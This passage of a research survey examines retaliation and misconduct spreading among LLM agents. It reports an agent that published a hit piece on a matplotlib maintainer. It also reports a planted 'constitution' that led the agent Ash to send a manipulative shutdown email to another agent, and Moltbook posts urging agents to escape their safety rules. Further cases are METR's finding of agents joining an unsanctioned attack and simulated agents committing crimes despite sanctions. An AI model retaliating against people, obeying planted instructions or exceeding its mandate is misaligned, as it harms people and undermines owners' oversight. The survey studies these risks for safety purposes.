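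In the second study, agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few went there. In the third, they could report from anywhere and filed about one report for every three crimes. In four of five pairs of runs, the run with the signed record had fewer crimes than the run with witnesses.

Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the third study, but they did not stop it from committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the offender's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as further conflict rather than as a penalty.

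The penalties were also too low to make crime unprofitable. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an agent gained 80 points of Influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected loss was about 69 points, less than the gain. To make intimidation unprofitable, agents would have had to report at least 38 per cent of cases with certain proof, or 78 per cent with witnesses. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain would have changed Anchor's behaviour.

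Reporting also exposed agents to attack. In the second study, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them, and in the third they committed 32. Some of these may not have been revenge, since Anchor often attacked other agents anyway.

### One offender and very different runs

Anchor committed 90 per cent of the crimes in the second study, 86 per cent in the third and all of them in the fourth. In the original Grok town, by contrast, five of the ten agents committed violations on the first day. CoordX World is therefore a better test of how to restrain one persistent aggressor than of how to stop a quarrel from spreading.

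The number of crimes varied widely between runs with identical rules. In the second study, the five runs with a signed record had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. If crimes were independent and equally likely in every run, most counts would fall between about 38 and 66. The wider spread could mean that some crimes led to others, or that Anchor behaved differently from run to run. With only three to five runs per version, the researchers did not test for statistical significance. Because runs can vary this much, it is also risky to compare the original towns, which each have figures from only one published run.

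### When the enforcer cheats

The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations. In one version, the organisation that owned Anchor ran the software that blocked crimes and judged reports. This worked as long as the software was run honestly. The researchers then programmed the software to let through crimes by that organisation's agents, delete them from the log and file false reports against the other agents.

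Anchor committed 71 crimes over five runs. The host rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports. When each organisation checked every action itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers had expected these results from the design. Nobody tried to attack the protocol itself.

More surprisingly, the victims showed no sign of retaliating, although they had been told in the prompt that the software would refuse crime tools. Agents from the other two organisations suffered 32 of Anchor's crimes but attempted only five against agents of the cheating organisation, compared with six when the host was honest and no crimes took place. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, but nobody proposed removing Anchor.

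### What blocking cannot reach

Blocking works on actions that software can identify in advance. Blocking can disable the intimidation tool, but an agent can still make the same threat in an ordinary message. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure hostile messages, lies or agreements to act against another agent, so towns with zero crimes may still have had plenty of conflict. In the original Claude town, agents misled one another without committing any crimes.

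A filter for threats and lies would have to interpret each message in context. "I know where you live" could be a threat or an offer to deliver something, and whether "I have no credits left" is a lie depends on the speaker's balance. Another language model could do this checking, but it would make mistakes, and agents could rephrase a threat to get past it.

Agents that can no longer commit one kind of offense may also switch to another. In one run of the first study, the software allowed a limited number of each crime. Once the agents reached the limit for intimidation, they moved on to punching. If the software blocked every physical attack, they might turn to threats and false accusations.

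Some actions are harmful only in certain circumstances. Cancelling another user's job can be sabotage, but in the shared computing task that Paliskara and colleagues studied, runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs without it. The four blocked crime tools had few legitimate uses, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure what honest agents lose when a rule is too broad. Software also can't block an agent's refusal to trade or share food, and such a refusal can be enough to starve another agent.

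## Do the simulated results apply to deployed agents?

Deployed agents mostly answer email, write code and handle bookings. They have real accounts and an owner who can switch them off, and they have no tool for physical violence. Their conflicts may be very different from those in the simulated towns.

Small changes in a simulation's wording can change how its agents behave. Many studies ran each version only a few times, although identical runs can differ widely, as they did in the rebuilt Grok town. Many also used cheap or already old models, and newer ones could be calmer or more aggressive.

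The models may also be playing a part. Their training text includes a lot of fiction, where feuds usually get worse, and a town full of quarrelsome characters may resemble the start of such a story. Researchers could test this by running the same town twice, once with a prompt that presents it as fiction and once with a prompt that presents it as a real system. The closest evidence comes from Masumori and Ikegami, whose GPT-4o agents attacked less often when the prompt called the world a game. One would expect the opposite if GPT-4o attacked because it took the world for fiction, but the experiment was very small.

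### How far a change of format moves the results

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should check whether a result survives reasonable changes to the simulation before drawing conclusions from it. To show why, they had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, 30 times for each version of the simulation.

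Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player whose goal is to maximise its payoff. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. In other versions they changed the description of the game, for example by calling the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". They also presented past rounds as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

The next table shows the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions, in percentage points. The figures come from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team.

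| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when the history of earlier rounds was written as a paragraph, and 23.0 per cent when it was a bullet list. A researcher who tried only one format could have concluded that the model is almost perfectly cooperative, or that it is mostly selfish. The format had a statistically significant effect only for GPT-5.2. The test changed the history's format, not the number of rounds it covered, so it doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding about history length.

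Technical failures could explain part of the effect of the persona's format. The program recorded a defection if it could not read an agent's answer after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would make agents look less cooperative.

For three of the four models, the format mattered more when the opponent was another copy of the same model. Switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75.2 percentage points against its own copy, but by an average of 27.1 points against four simple programs. Retaliation could explain the difference, because a format that makes each copy slightly more likely to defect also gives the other copy more defections to retaliate against. However, three of the four programs ignored the agent's moves (one always cooperated, one always defected and one moved at random), so they could not have amplified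 the format's effect.

The team's own results also changed from one paper to the next. In a second simulation, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network. In the first paper, GPT-5.2 agents interacted more with like-minded agents when they saw ten posts at a time instead of five, while the share of agents active in each round made no significant difference. In the follow-up, the share of active agents made a significant difference and the number of posts did not. Ye and colleagues had changed their statistical method between the two papers, and possibly other settings.

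Ye and colleagues accept that every research method is sensitive to its design, but they point out that other fields have routine checks for this and simulations with language models do not. Because such checks take substantial resources, they would ask for only a few when a study merely suggests a hypothesis, and for many more when it is meant to guide policy.

They also distinguish changes in presentation from changes in substance. If a town turned violent only when the personas were written as bullet lists, the violence would be an artefact of the format. If it turned violent only when punching restored Influence, the result would still be informative, but only about towns with that incentive.

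### Deployed agents have prompts too

A deployed agent also acts from a prompt, and often from a role written by its owner. If a bullet list can turn a cooperative agent into a selfish one in an experiment, an owner could cause the same change by accident while tidying up the agent's instructions. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a risk in itself, as well as a reason to distrust any single simulation. This shows that some prompts could make a deployed agent hostile, but not how many owners use such prompts.

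Many owners run their agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging accounts, tools and a stored memory. The model reads a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality, on every turn. The default version includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The owner of an OpenClaw agent may not know what its prompt contains, unlike researchers who run a simulated town.

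### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed the request. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*).

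Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. PC Gamer reports that matplotlib's volunteers had been coping with a flood of AI-generated code. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners, to bring new people into the project. They later decided the improvement wasn't worth making.

Shambaugh considers two explanations. A person may have told the agent to write the attack, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the agent may have been following general instructions to be helpful, resourceful and opinionated, and treated the refusal as an attack on its purpose. Shambaugh thinks the difference matters little, since the agent published the attack either way. It matters more when comparing this case with the towns, because an agent ordered to attack someone has not started retaliating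 on its own.

The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its personality file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator did not know when some of these lines were added, and assumed the file had changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for agents. This account is convenient for the operator, but if it is true, nobody ordered the attack, although the agent had an instruction that favoured confrontation, as some characters in Emergence World did.

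The case resembles retaliation in a social dilemma. Shambaugh's refusal was not hostile, but the agent's reply was, because it damaged Shambaugh's standing. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its post rather than to Shambaugh's account or the original discussion. The same can happen when agents gossip and listeners hear only one side.

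The news site Ars Technica then published an article with quotes that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. This harmed Shambaugh further, but it was an error that spread rather than a second attack.

### Agents with real accounts and tools

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of a computer. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

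None of the 16 cases in the paper shows one agent retaliating against another. But the researchers were looking for security flaws rather than retaliation, people prompted most of what the agents did, and the agents had few reasons to compete. In one test, two agents instructed to keep answering each other exchanged messages for at least nine days and ended up designing a coordination protocol together.

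The closest thing to a hostile act between agents came from an agent outside the group. A researcher had asked an agent named Ash to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash couldn't delete single emails, so it wiped its whole email set-up, with the researcher's approval, and later wrote about this on Moltbook. The outside agent then put Ash on a public "arrests" list for "credential theft". The accusation was wrong, since the researcher who shared the password had asked for the deletion. Shapira and colleagues report no reply from Ash.

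Two other agents, Doug and Mira, settled a disagreement peacefully. A researcher had asked both to move a file, and only Mira had agreed. After both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request seemed to be an attempt at manipulation. Mira explained its reasons, accepted the criticism and promised to be more careful. Doug's warning about a third party made both agents more cautious without turning them against each other.

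When a person verbally attacked Ash, it gave in instead of retaliating. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected each remedy as insufficient, and Ash went on to delete names from its memory, show what it had removed and agree to leave the server. It refused to reveal its full memory file, and it offered to delete the file but later refused. Its owner ended the episode with one message telling Ash it could stay. An agent that concedes this easily is unlikely to start a feud, but people can exploit it by acting offended.

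Harmful behaviour did spread through planted instructions. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a written constitution that the researcher could edit, and then added a "security test day" on which agents should try to make other agents shut down. Ash sent a manipulative email to another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the constitution with a third agent, Jarvis, without being asked, although the paper does not report that Jarvis acted on it.

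In a later test, someone posing as Ash's owner made a false accusation against an invented person, and Ash emailed it to all its contacts. Such an email could turn many agents against an innocent one, even if the sender had no earlier conflict with it. But one agent refused to broadcast a disguised message telling other agents to leak data and spread a false alarm.

### Conflict on Moltbook

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents can post directly. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents there over nine days, soon after the site opened in January 2026. A keyword search found 74,138 mentions of conflict and 81,219 of cooperation. These counts don't show how often agents fought, because a conflict keyword can also appear in a calm discussion of war.

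Only 4.1 per cent of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. For two agents to quarrel in a thread, one has to attack the other's post, the other has to answer, and the first has to respond. Only about 310 of the 345,580 comments (0.09 per cent) were deep enough in a thread to be such a response. Agents could also have feuded across separate posts, but the low share of two-way contact suggests that this was uncommon.

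Zhang and colleagues report that "attack posts" scored six times as high as other posts. They define attacks as attempts to manipulate readers, such as urging agents to break free of their safety rules, not insults between agents. The scores are also hard to trust. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the data, and one agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system. Four posts account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. Comment counts are probably a better guide, and attack posts received about twice as many comments as other posts.

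It's also unclear how many of these agents acted independently. Activity followed the waking hours of people in North America and Europe, and 13.7 per cent of the agents showed signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or numbered names. Their owners may have caused some of the apparent conflicts between agents.

### Ignored problems and locked files

Agents that work together can do harm without any hostility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves problems to the others. Agents in teams made fewer checks and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

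Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting the agents chat as a group or criticise one another did not reliably help. In a quarrel, passive bystanders could keep the branching number down by not joining in, but they wouldn't stop the fight either. A safety lead would at least be responsible for stepping in.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks that involve conflicts with other agents. The conflicts are contradictory reports, competing permissions or locked files. For example, another agent might report that a software update is working when the live data show it has failed. The other agents exist only in written messages and logs, so they can't retaliate.

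GPT-6 Astra, the best performer, met 66.8 per cent of the individual requirements on average but completed only 28.7 per cent of the tasks in full. Weaker models often believed false reports, while stronger ones checked them against screenshots. Finding a contradiction was easier than resolving it. In 12 of the 20 scenarios, the models completed 28.1 per cent of tasks that only required them to investigate and 11.0 per cent of those that also required them to resolve the conflict. In the other eight scenarios, included for comparison, no task required the models to resolve a conflict, and they completed the corresponding tasks at almost the same rate. With so few scenarios, the evidence for the gap is borderline (*p* = 0.052).

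In tests by Lai and colleagues, even the best models failed more than 58 per cent of the closing steps, such as unlocking a shared file or handing a task to another agent. To the agent that needs the file, this could look like a refusal to share. Such a failure is similar to an accidental defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but the rate was much higher than in the games with noise, which usually flipped 10 per cent of moves or fewer. The tasks were designed to be difficult, so agents probably forget less often in ordinary work. But if deployed agents did retaliate, these failures would still give them many occasions to do so.

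### Which cases show retaliation or spread?

Misconduct can also spread among agents without a quarrel between them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an unsanctioned attack on another company. The table groups this and the other cases by what they show.

| Case | Retaliation | Spread between agents | Poor coordination |
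|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | Yes, against a person | No | No |
| "Arrests" list | No | A false accusation, with no known effect | No |
| Ash's planted constitution | No | Yes, through shared instructions | No |
| Moltbook | Not measured | Manipulative posts drew many comments | Not measured |
| METR's finding | No | Yes, hundreds of agents joined | No |
| *Aligning AI Teams* | No | No | Yes |
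| CLASHarness | Impossible in this test | Impossible in this test | Yes |

None of these cases contains an escalation cascade. The parts of a cascade have appeared, but in different systems and under different conditions. The only clear retaliation was by one agent against a person.

Owners may be one reason these disputes stayed short. Ash's owner overruled an hour of concessions with a single message. But not every owner steps in, and MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after it published the attack. A feud between agents with different owners could also be hard to notice, because owners would normally see only their own agent's logs.
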